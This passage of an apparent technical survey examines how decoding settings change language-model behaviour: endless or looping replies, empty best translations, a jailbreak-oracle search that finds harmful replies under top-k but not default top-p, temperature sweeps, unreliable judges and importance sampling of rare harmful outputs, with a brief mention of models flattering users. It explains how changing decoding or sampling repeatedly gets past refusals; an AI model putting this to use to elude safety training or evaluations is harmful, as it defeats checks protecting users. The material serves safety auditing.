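All these bounds start from a failure probability under some decoding rule. A developer might prefer to start from the model itself and argue, say, that its internal state settles that a request calls for a refusal. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026, preprint) represents what a prompt commits the model to as a probability distribution over possible states of affairs, and decoding as a separate function from those states to outputs. A statement counts as settled when it is true with probability 1 under the distribution.

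Alpay and Alakkad prove that a model's state can settle on one correct answer while the decoding function puts most of its probability elsewhere, and that a decoder can produce an acceptable answer nearly every time even though the state has not settled on any answer. Neither property therefore implies the other. They prove this by constructing such cases, which rules out a general inference but gives no estimate of how often real models behave this way. They also stress that their states describe behaviour from the outside and are not a claim about what happens inside the network.

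To draw conclusions about a network's outputs from its internal state, an auditor needs to assume that the decoding rule follows that state faithfully. The amplification factor M does not justify this assumption, because it compares one decoding rule with another. An auditor who finds that a network represents a request as dangerous still has to bound the failure probability under at least one decoding rule, by measurement or by proof, before using any of the factors above to derive a bound under a second rule.

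## Proofs and tests: good properties that a decoding rule removes

Top-p sampling can multiply the probability of an m-token reply by at most (1/p)^m. This factor has no upper limit if replies can be arbitrarily long, and a property that holds with probability 1 under plain sampling can disappear completely. The clearest example is termination, because a model whose replies end with probability 1 under plain sampling may never end a reply under top-p sampling.

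### Replies that never end

A model ends its reply by producing an end token, which has a logit like any other token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call a model consistent if plain sampling produces an endless output with probability 0. The paper's definition of "recurrent" includes transformers, the design behind today's large language models.

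Most models are consistent because standard components such as layer normalization keep the network's internal values, and therefore its logits, within fixed limits. The end token then has a probability of at least some fixed ξ > 0 at every step, so the chance that a reply is still running after t steps is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks towards 0. Even if ξ is only 0.001, fewer than one reply in 20,000 runs past 10,000 tokens.

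This argument fails if the decoding rule discards tokens, because the end token may be among them. Welleck and colleagues prove that there is a consistent model that produces endless output with probability 1 under any rule that keeps only the most probable tokens, even if the rule leaves out just one. They build a small network in which the end token always has a negative logit and every other token a positive one, so the end token always ranks last. Greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling therefore never select it, and nucleus sampling leaves it out whenever its probability is below 1 − p.

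This existence proof rules out any general theorem that a model that terminates under plain sampling also terminates under the usual decoding rules. It doesn't show how often trained models lose this property. A model can lose it even when the end token isn't especially improbable. Suppose that at every step three ordinary tokens have probability 33% each and the end token has 1%.

| Decoding rule | Probability of ending at each step | Average length |
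|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1% | 100 tokens |
| T = 0.5, no truncation | 0.03% | about 3,300 tokens |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0 | endless |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0 | endless |
| Greedy | 0 | endless |

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the end token, so replies at T = 0.5 still end with probability 1, but they are 33 times as long.

To see whether this happens in practice, Welleck and colleagues trained two older kinds of network, a tanh-RNN and an LSTM, on Wikipedia text. They gave each network the first ten tokens of a sentence and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. None did under plain sampling. Under greedy decoding, 12.35% of the tanh-RNN's continuations did, and 1.53% of the LSTM's. Beam search with two partial outputs lowered these rates to 1.38% and 0.07%, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.2 to 0.06% and 0.13%. When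 they fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, an early transformer, 37.91% of its greedy continuations reached a lower limit of 500 tokens. A test with a finite limit can't distinguish a very long reply from an endless one, and all these models are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest.

### Two ways to restore termination

One remedy is to always keep the end token among the allowed tokens, however low it ranks. Rescaling can only raise the probabilities of the tokens that remain, so the end token is at least as probable as it was under plain sampling, and the (1 − ξ)^t argument applies again. In the experiments, a few continuations still passed the limit with this version of nucleus sampling (0.04% and 0.01%), which Welleck and colleagues attribute to the limit being finite. A reply can still repeat itself for a long time before it ends.

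Greedy decoding needs a different remedy because it always picks the top-ranked token, so keeping the end token available doesn't help. Welleck and colleagues changed the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step. After t steps it is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t, where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. Once the probability exceeds one half, the end token ranks first and greedy decoding must stop.

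With ε = 0.001 this happens within about 693 steps, and with ε = 0.0001 it can take about 6,930. This is consistent with the experiments, in which every greedy continuation ended within the 1,500-token limit at ε = 0.001, but a few (0.02% and 0.18%) did not at ε = 0.0001.

The guarantee now covers greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling, because it is part of the model and not of any one rule. But it made GPT-2 worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25. A rule that masks the end token would still produce endless output.

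### When the most probable output is empty

Finding the most probable complete output turned out to be a bad idea in machine translation, though it might seem better than greedy decoding, which chooses one token at a time.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that is certain to find the model's most probable translation. The program starts with the translation that beam search finds, then explores others from left to right. Because adding a token cannot raise a partial translation's probability, the program can abandon each one as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. This search is too slow for everyday use, but it is useful for studying the model's distribution.

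They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a transformer that translates into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial outputs | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
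| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The network's most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences. For three other networks, the share ranged from 25.8% to 47.7%.

The product rule accounts for much of this. An empty translation contains only the end token, so its probability is a single factor. A 40-token translation whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.85 has a probability of only 0.15%. If the empty translation has a probability of 0.2%, it is the most probable output, even though plain sampling would return it only about once in 500 attempts. In the test, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

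This explains why a wider beam can make translations worse. A narrow beam drops the empty translation at the first step, because ten or more first tokens rank above the end token. A wider beam keeps it, and its probability then stays fixed while every unfinished translation loses probability with each new token, until the empty one is the best in the beam. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, reports that BLEU for English to German peaked at a beam of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that ordinary translation models need "just the right amount of beam search errors."

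Simple corrections helped only partly. Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, and many of the most probable ones were then 30% to 50% of its length, so the bias is towards short outputs in general, not just empty ones. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the output gave translations of about the right length. But on the half of the test set where they could run this search exactly, it scored 36.4, below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam search of width ten.

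*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extends exact search from the single most probable translation to the k most probable, so that researchers can judge how well a model ranks its best candidates without search errors distorting the result. Josifoski and colleagues compared probability with quality across several tasks and found that probability predicts quality well when the task and data match those used in training. In that case they would keep beam search. When the data or the goal has changed, they recommend adding a second model that estimates the quality of partial outputs. They count non-toxic text generation among the tasks where the goal has changed, since GPT-2 was trained to predict web text, toxic or not, and its most probable output may therefore be harmful.

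### Repetition in reasoning models

A newer version of the termination problem affects reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics competition at temperatures from 0 to 1, drawing 20 replies per problem at each temperature. They counted a reply as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared in it at least 20 times.

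Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperature, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family looped in 76% of replies, and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of replies, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of replies to the hardest problems and 13% of replies to the easiest.

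Pipis and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in learning, and they show how such errors produce loops using a small artificial task. A transformer has to walk through a graph from a start point to a goal. At each step, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, a model that learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore always move forward and reach the goal.

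But at one junction, five branches lead onwards and the right one is hard to work out. A network that can't tell them apart splits the 0.7 evenly, so each branch gets 0.14 and the jump back is the most probable single step. As in the earlier example of one harmful opening and seven refusals, lowering the temperature then makes that step more likely, from 30% at T = 1 to 48% at T = 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. Trained networks behaved much as expected, reaching the goal only 5.48% of the time under greedy decoding, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

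Very small errors in a network's probabilities can make it fail under greedy decoding. In another version, the right behaviour at the junction is to choose each branch with probability 0.2 and to start again after a wrong choice. The trained network was off by only about 0.05 per branch, but it tended to favour the same branches on every visit. At temperature 1 its walks were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.56 steps against 29.92), and it almost always reached the goal. Under greedy decoding it kept taking the same wrong branches and reached the goal only 44% of the time. An auditor who tested this network by sampling at temperature 1 would find almost nothing wrong with it.

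Pipis and colleagues observed that real models tend to become more likely to repeat a text the more they have already repeated it. They reproduced this in the artificial task by making one training example in 1,000 a pure loop.

They call raising the temperature a "stopgap" because it breaks loops but leaves the wrong probabilities in place. Smaller models still write longer replies than larger ones at high temperature. Changing the training data worked better in the artificial task. When the training walks were slightly less likely to revisit a branch, greedy decoding stopped looping and always reached the goal. It is not yet known whether something similar works for full-size reasoning models.

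### What developers recommend

Developers now warn about this in their documentation. Alibaba's Qwen team writes "DO NOT use greedy decoding" in the model card for its open-weight model Qwen3-8B, citing worse performance and "endless repetitions". For reasoning, the team recommends T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20.

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* recommends "keeping the temperature parameter at its default value of 1.0" and warns that lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance," especially on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's newer Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

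Qwen's recommended temperature has also gone up. Qwen released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card (*Qwen3.8 27B*) recommends T = 1.0 for reasoning. The card keeps top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20, so the decoding rule can still exclude the end token.

Following these recommendations doesn't guarantee that replies will end, so developers add other measures. Qwen suggests raising the presence penalty, a setting that lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, but warns that high values can make the model mix languages. Qwen's *Quickstart* describes a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens, the software stops it, inserts a sentence saying that time is short, and has the model write its answer.

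A hard token limit guarantees that output ends, but the result may not be usable. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that when they sent more than 100 prompts at once, 3–5% of requests looped until they hit the limit, and the interface then returned the unfinished internal reasoning as the answer. This is one user's account, not a controlled measurement, but a test that checked only for termination would count these requests as successes.

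Most jailbreak evaluations use greedy decoding, as Lin and colleagues point out, but some developers of reasoning models tell users to avoid it. If a greedy reply loops until it is cut off, a judge may find nothing harmful in it and record a pass, although the same model at its recommended temperature might have finished a harmful answer. Pipis and colleagues measured looping on mathematics problems, not harmful requests, so it is unclear how often this happens. Evaluators could find out by reporting how many replies reached the end token alongside how many the judge marked as failures.

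## Experiments that keep the weights and change the decoding settings

The amplification factors limit how far a failure rate can rise when the decoding rule changes, but a trained model may never come near that limit. Researchers can measure the actual change by keeping the weights, prompts and judge fixed and changing only the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues have done this most thoroughly, with a test they call the jailbreak oracle.

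### What the jailbreak oracle asks

The test takes a model M, a prompt p, a decoding rule D, a judge J and a likelihood threshold τ. It asks whether there is a response r such that

P_D(r | M, p) ≥ τ(|r|) and J(p, r) = 1

Here |r| is the length of the response in tokens, and J(p, r) = 1 means that the judge counts it as a jailbreak. The threshold is

τ(n) = ε × L_n

where L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of a response, over responses of at least n tokens drawn under the same rule, and ε is a number that the auditor chooses. Lin and colleagues estimated L_n from replies to harmless prompts.

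Multiplying the threshold by L_n compares each reply with a typical one of its own length. A fixed threshold would not work, because longer replies have much lower probabilities. If each token has a probability of about 0.9, a 20-token reply has a probability of 12% and a 200-token reply has one of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A threshold of one in 10,000 would rule out every 200-token reply, harmful or harmless, and one low enough to admit those would also admit short replies that the model would almost never write.

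Lin and colleagues mostly use ε = 10⁻⁴, which they describe as covering jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 generations. That is roughly right if a harmful reply has an improbable opening and then continues as predictably as an ordinary answer, but the definition doesn't guarantee this pattern. In the example above, a single 200-token reply at the threshold has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, so nobody would ever see that exact text. How often users see some harmful reply depends on how many such texts there are, which the test doesn't count because it stops at the first one.

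The threshold also changes with the decoding rule, because L_n does. A rule that spreads probability more widely makes typical replies less probable, which lowers the threshold in absolute terms.

If the search finds a harmful response, it returns the text, which anyone with the weights can check, so the finding is proof as far as one trusts the judge. If the search finishes without finding one, it rules out only harmful responses above the threshold, for that prompt and that rule. If it runs out of time, it covers only the part of the space it reached. Lin and colleagues therefore call their program, BOA, a falsification tool that gives lower bounds on vulnerability. Upper bounds on the probability of failure require other methods, such as random sampling for statistical bounds or formal verification for proven ones.

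### Results under the default settings

The 128 test prompts come from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from the chemical and biological requests in another set, HarmBench. Lin and colleagues ran BOA for ten minutes per prompt on eight open-weight models, using each model's default settings. For comparison, they drew ordinary samples until these had used as many tokens as BOA.

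| Model | Default settings | Harmful reply found by sampling | Found by BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | T = 0.9, top-p 0.6 | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | T = 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
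| Qwen 2.5 72B | T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 3.9% | 7.0% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling failed to find a harmful reply for about half of the prompts where the model could produce one. The share of prompts for which BOA found a harmful reply also depends on ε. It was 12.5% at ε = 1, where the reply has to be at least as probable as a typical harmless one, and 31.25% at ε = 10⁻⁸.

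The searches that found nothing are mostly inconclusive. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA ran out of time on 89 of the 128 prompts (69.5%), found a harmful reply for 31, and completed the search without finding one for only 8. The 70B version timed out on 41.4%, which leaves 58 completed searches.

The difference comes from the size of the search space. Under the default settings, the 8B model had on average 2.33 candidate tokens per step and its refusals were about 23 tokens long. The 70B model had 1.77 candidates and 12-token refusals. On these averages, there are about 280 million possible replies as long as a typical refusal for the 8B model, and fewer than a thousand for the 70B model.

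### Changing the settings

Lin and colleagues then varied the decoding rule for Llama 3.1 8B, trying top-p at 0.8 and 0.9, top-k at 5, 10 and 20, and temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. With top-k, BOA found a harmful reply for over 90% of the 128 prompts at every value of k, compared with 24% under the default. It therefore found harmful replies under top-k for at least 85 prompts where it had found none under the default. Lin and colleagues highlight 30 prompts on which BOA failed under the default but succeeded under any of the alternatives.

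Another experiment used prompts that automated attack methods had rewritten to get past a model's refusals. Counting only the greedy reply, one attack succeeded on 25% of prompts against Llama 3.1 and another on 13% against Qwen 3. BOA found harmful replies to 39% and 47% of the same prompts, respectively.

One model held up under both rules. It had been trained with latent adversarial training, which teaches a network to behave safely even when its internal activations are disturbed. BOA found no harmful replies under this model's default settings, and found them for only 2.3% of prompts (3 of 128) under top-k with k = 5. So the large gap between top-p and top-k is not inevitable. Interpreting this result also requires the model's refusal rate on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would also score 0%.

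### Smaller sweeps

Other researchers have varied the settings in a simpler way, by drawing replies and counting the bad ones.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested two reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model to imitate its larger R1. Safety got worse at higher temperatures. For the 7B model, the share of prompts on which all five sampled replies were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference.

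Neither model was very safe at its default settings (T = 0.6, top-p 0.95). Only 35% of the 7B model's replies to StrongREJECT, a set of policy-violating requests, were safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, ran a similar sweep on the same two models after extra safety training with PreSafe. In their main tests, PreSafe cut the 7B model's failure rate on StrongREJECT from 66% to 5.4%.

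In the sweep, failures rose with temperature, top-p and top-k, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, failures rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8. Chen and colleagues normally evaluate at 0.6, so their headline figures come from the range where failures were lower.

*S-Eval* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found much the same. It tested models from the Qwen and LLaMA-2 families at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, top-k up to 100 and top-p up to 1, changing one setting at a time and leaving the other two at their defaults. Safety scores fell steadily as temperature or top-p rose. As top-k rose, they fell at first and then levelled off.

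Yuan and colleagues tested each model only on prompts it had answered safely under greedy decoding, so its safety score started out perfect and could only stay the same or fall under other settings. They excluded the prompts it had answered unsafely under greedy decoding, some of which it might have answered safely under sampling.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, raised the temperature further in tests of seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 2,650 prompts and ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures. Among replies at T = 2.0 to prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84% to 98% across models and prompt sets.

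For reasoning models, another part of the decoding rule can matter far more than temperature. Jiang and colleagues forced the models to begin with an empty reasoning section, so that they answered at once. With the same weights and greedy decoding, the share of safe replies from the 7B model rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak. No change of temperature in any of these studies had an effect that large. However, Chen and colleagues found that turning off reasoning lowered the same model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition from 50.0% to 19.3%.

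### Why the studies disagree about top-k

Top-k looks like the most dangerous setting in the oracle study and almost irrelevant in SafeChain because the studies measure different things. The oracle study tests whether a harmful reply exists above a threshold, while the sweeps count how often harmful replies occur. A setting can make a harmful reply possible for nearly every prompt even if such replies remain rare.

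In the earlier example, "Sorry" has probability 0.989, "Unfortunately" 0.010 and "Sure" 0.001, and "Sure" always leads to a harmful reply. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps all three.

| Decoding rule | Can "Sure" occur? | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9, T = 0.6 (Llama 3.1's default) | no | 0 |
| Top-k 5, T = 0.6 | yes | 0.001% |
| Top-k 5, T = 1 | yes | 0.1% |
| Top-k 5, T = 2 | yes | 2.8% |
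| Top-k 5 and top-p 0.9, T = 1 | no | 0 |

Switching from the default settings to top-k at T = 1 makes the harmful reply possible. But in a test with five samples per prompt, it would appear for only one prompt in 200, and the researchers would probably report no effect.

The table also shows that the effect of top-k depends on the other settings. Temperature sets how much probability goes to the unlikely tokens that top-k keeps, and top-p, if it is also on, can remove those tokens. When "Sorry" has probability 0.989, the nucleus at p = 0.9 contains only that token whether k is 5 or 50,000, so varying k at this top-p setting has no effect.

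Yuan and colleagues kept top-p at its default while they varied k, and they suggest that their results levelled off because top-p limited the effect of the extra tokens. They add that once k covers the tokens that separate safe replies from unsafe ones, further tokens have too little probability to matter. Top-p could also explain the SafeChain result, since the default settings for both of its models include top-p at 0.95.

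"Top-k is safe" and "top-k is unsafe" are both poor summaries. For an ordinary user who sends one request, how often the model gives a harmful reply matters more, while whether it can give one at all is closer to the relevant question for someone who sends the same harmful request thousands of times, or who runs the weights at home and keeps only the replies they want. A report on top-k sampling should also give the temperature and state whether top-p was on, because the same k can give opposite results depending on those settings.

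### Is alignment fitted to the default settings?

Lin and colleagues see their 30 prompts as support for an idea from Huang, Gupta and colleagues (*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, 2024) that safety training overfits to the default decoding settings. On this view, developers train and test a model under the same settings, so they find it safe there and don't notice that it is unsafe under others.

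A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning corrects only the replies a model produces in training. If a developer draws those replies with top-p at 0.9, an opening such as "Sure" with a probability of 0.1% never appears, so no penalty would push its probability lower. But Lin and colleagues say only that safety training "likely" uses the default settings, and their experiments do not compare models trained under different settings.

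A simpler explanation predicts the same results. Any training that puts nearly all the probability on refusals still leaves a little on other openings, because softmax never assigns zero. Top-p excludes those openings, while top-k can still sample them. A model trained with plain sampling, or with no sampling, would therefore show the same gap in safety between the two rules. The gap shows that safety depends on the decoding rule, but not that training caused this dependence by fitting one rule.

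The 30 prompts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Under the default settings, BOA completed its search without finding a harmful reply for only 8 prompts, so it must have run out of time on at least 22 of the 30. Those prompts may have harmful replies under the default settings too.

At a fixed temperature, the nucleus at p = 0.8 is always contained in the nucleus at p = 0.9, so any reply that is possible at 0.8 is also possible at 0.9, though less probable. If BOA finds a harmful reply at 0.8 but not at the default of 0.9, with the temperature unchanged, the default has not made the model safe. Either the search was too short, or the reply's probability fell below the threshold.

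If training had fitted safety to the default settings, a model should be safest at its defaults and less safe in either direction. The sweeps mostly show safety declining steadily as randomness increases, as expected if training left a small probability of unsafe responses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and three other models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Llama's safety decisions were most consistent at 0, below its default of 0.6. However, consistency is a different measure from safety, and none of these studies was designed to look for a peak in safety.

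An experiment could settle the matter by giving several copies of one model the same safety training, but drawing each copy's training replies under a different decoding rule. If the overfitting explanation is right, each copy should do best under the rule it was trained with. Overfitting is a reasonable hypothesis, but the existing evidence isn't enough to distinguish it from the simpler one. Auditors should test several settings in either case. Developers who have overfitted should vary the decoding settings during training, but otherwise doing so might achieve little, and methods such as latent adversarial training look more promising.

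### Judges and incoherent text

Part of the measured effect could come from the judges. High temperatures produce garbled text, and a judge that looks for refusals might count a garbled reply as a failure to refuse. Chen and colleagues define their failure rate as the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Taken literally, that definition would include gibberish, but they instruct the judge to count only replies that contain harmful content with specific details.

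Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their settings sweep. When they compared four candidate judges against the majority view, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 76.8%, meaning that the majority had cleared nearly a quarter of the replies it marked as harmful. They rated DeepSeek-V3.2 the best of the four and used it for their main results. The measured failure rate depends heavily on the judge. Before PreSafe training, the 8B model's failure rate on StrongREJECT was 52.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge and 32.3% with GPT-4o-mini. On WildJailbreak, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rate. Small effects of top-p or top-k in the sweep could easily be noise.

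Jiang and colleagues checked their judge, Llama Guard, against human labels on 272 replies and found it 88.2% accurate. All those replies were generated at a temperature of 0.6, so the check is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on text generated at 1.2.

The oracle study has a different problem, which is how it chose its judge. Lin and colleagues used a judging method that agrees closely with human raters, but they chose the model to run it by comparing discovery rates. On Llama 2 7B, the rate was 35% with a simple word filter, 52.6% with a 7B judge and 70% with a 3B judge, and they kept the 3B judge. A judge that wrongly marks harmless replies as harmful would also raise the discovery rate. The study also counts some mild cases, such as one in which the model declines to write a thread calling global warming a hoax, then writes a sample with a disclaimer.

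However, judging errors cannot easily explain the large gap between top-k and top-p, since Lin and colleagues used the same judge for both. Garbled text is also an unlikely explanation, because top-k at 5 limits each step to the five most likely tokens and should produce fairly coherent replies. A lenient judge could still exaggerate the gap if top-k produces more borderline replies.

There is direct evidence that incoherent replies don't account for all the refusals lost at high temperatures. Howard and colleagues had three judges classify replies by majority vote, and counted coherent replies separately. At T = 2.0, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Some of those replies may be harmless or even better than the refusal, because about half of the test prompts were ones a model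 should answer. The figures therefore measure how easily sampling overturns refusals, and only partly how often harm results.

Incoherence can also make a model look safer. Larsen drew five replies to each of 876 harmful prompts at each temperature, and had a judge label each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed across the five draws rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. But the share of replies that fully complied was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the replies may have been too incoherent to answer the request. If so, newer samplers that keep text coherent at high temperatures remove some accidental protection. Howard and colleagues warn of this, and propose a decoding rule that generates a greedy reply first, returns it if it matches known refusals, and otherwise samples as usual. The rule raised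 the share of refusals kept at T = 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%.

Larsen's results also qualify the earlier point that one greedy run is enough to check a prompt, because labels changed on 5% to 12% of prompts at T = 0, depending on the model. The likely causes are small rounding differences in parallel computation on GPUs, which can change which token ranks first, and judges that label similar text differently. For Qwen 2.5, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes.

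Most of the instability occurred on less harmful requests. Requests for copyrighted text made up 112 of the 876 prompts, and 89% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 80% of the replies to a prompt shared a label. The share was 22% for requests about hacking and zero for requests about self-harm. A single average over a test set can therefore combine consistent refusals of dangerous requests with inconsistent replies to requests for song lyrics.

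### From small open models to frontier systems

These experiments need control over the decoding rule, so nearly all of them use open-weight models that a university laboratory can run. SafeChain and PreSafe varied the settings only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the oracle study ran its full top-k sweep on one 8B model.

Llama 3.1 8B, though small, is enough to refute the general claim that a model safe under its default settings is safe under any reasonable settings. Temperature, top-k and top-p also act on the probabilities in the same way whether a model has 8 billion parameters or a trillion.

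The size of the effect doesn't carry over from one model to another, because it depends on how much probability the model assigns to harmful replies. Larger models may well assign less. In SafeChain, the share of safe replies to StrongREJECT under default sampling rose from 24.7% for a 1.5B model to 93.7% for the full 671B R1. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, it rose only from 49.6% to 72.4%. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 also had fewer harmful replies within reach than the 8B version. But Yuan and colleagues found that safety within a model family rose with size but fell at the largest size, so auditors shouldn't extrapolate far from either result.

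Operators of commercial systems choose the decoding rule and may add filters around the model. Jiang and colleagues tested two models through their developers' interfaces and warn that external filters may have made the models look safer than they are. Users of such a system may be unable to switch to top-k sampling. In that case, a top-k result would be little evidence of what they could obtain, though it would matter if the weights leaked.

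Only the developer can run the oracle on closed weights, and Lin and colleagues propose doing this before release. At ten minutes per prompt, their 128 prompts take at most about 21 hours for each decoding rule on an 8B model. Larger models generate tokens more slowly, and in ten minutes BOA reached about 17 tokens into the replies of the 70B Llama, compared with 23 for the 8B. Whether that is deep enough depends on how long the model's refusals are and how many alternatives it has at each step. A developer can measure both before starting the search.

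## Experiments that keep the settings and draw many samples

Most of the sweeps drew only five or ten replies per prompt at each setting, so they would usually miss a harmful reply that appears once in a thousand draws. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the temperature at 1 and drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with no jailbreak wording. A small judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, they generated one greedy reply to each request.

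| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of requests with a harmful reply rose from about 5 to about 230. The two columns differ in both the decoding rule and the number of draws, but the share of affected requests rose steadily as Angell's team added draws at the same temperature, so repetition accounts for much of the gap. Llama 3.1's default settings would probably give a lower figure, because they include top-p at 0.9.

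A request that produced no harmful reply in testing isn't necessarily safe. Zero failures in 10,000 draws show, with 95% confidence, only that the per-draw failure probability is below 0.03%, which would still allow up to 300 harmful replies in a million draws.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer draws

Counting is an expensive way to measure small probabilities. If a request has a failure probability of one in 10,000, an auditor needs about a million draws to measure it to within roughly 10%. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead, a standard method for rare events. They draw replies from a different model, called the proposal, which gives harmful replies often, and then correct for the difference:

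estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the replies drawn from the proposal, P(xᵢ) is the probability of reply xᵢ under the tested model, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal. The value h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge marks the reply as harmful and 0 otherwise. The proposal is the tested model with its internal activations altered so that it refuses less, which requires access to the weights.

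Suppose the tested model opens a reply with "Sure" once in 10,000 draws, the proposal does so half the time, and "Sure" always leads to the same harmful text. Each harmful reply from the proposal then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 260 of 500 draws are harmful, the estimate is 260 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.000104, which is close to the true value of 0.0001. With 500 draws from the tested model itself, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply and estimating the probability as 0.

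The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful reply the tested model can produce. But a single run can be badly wrong if the proposal rarely produces one kind of harmful reply. Suppose the only harmful replies are "Sure" and "Certainly", and the tested model produces each with probability 0.00005, while the proposal produces "Sure" half of the time and "Certainly" once in 100,000 draws on average. In 99.5% of runs, 500 draws contain no "Certainly", and the estimate is about half the true value. In nearly all the others, a single "Certainly" has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1%, roughly 100 times the true value. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing a proposal close to the tested model and mixing in some of that model's own probabilities.

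They checked the method by comparing estimates from 1,000 proposal draws per request with estimates from 10,000 ordinary draws, and the two agreed for most requests. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws overall, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The saving was largest for the rarest behaviours. This also held when they measured how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to harmless questions.

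However, ordinary sampling can't check the smallest estimates. The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary draws produced nothing harmful, and even ten harmful replies in 10,000 draws are compatible with any probability from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. They may be right, but their accuracy depends on the proposal covering every important kind of harmful reply.

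### The same request in other words

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. They asked for paraphrases and did not search for jailbreaks. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The estimates for a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes were as follows.

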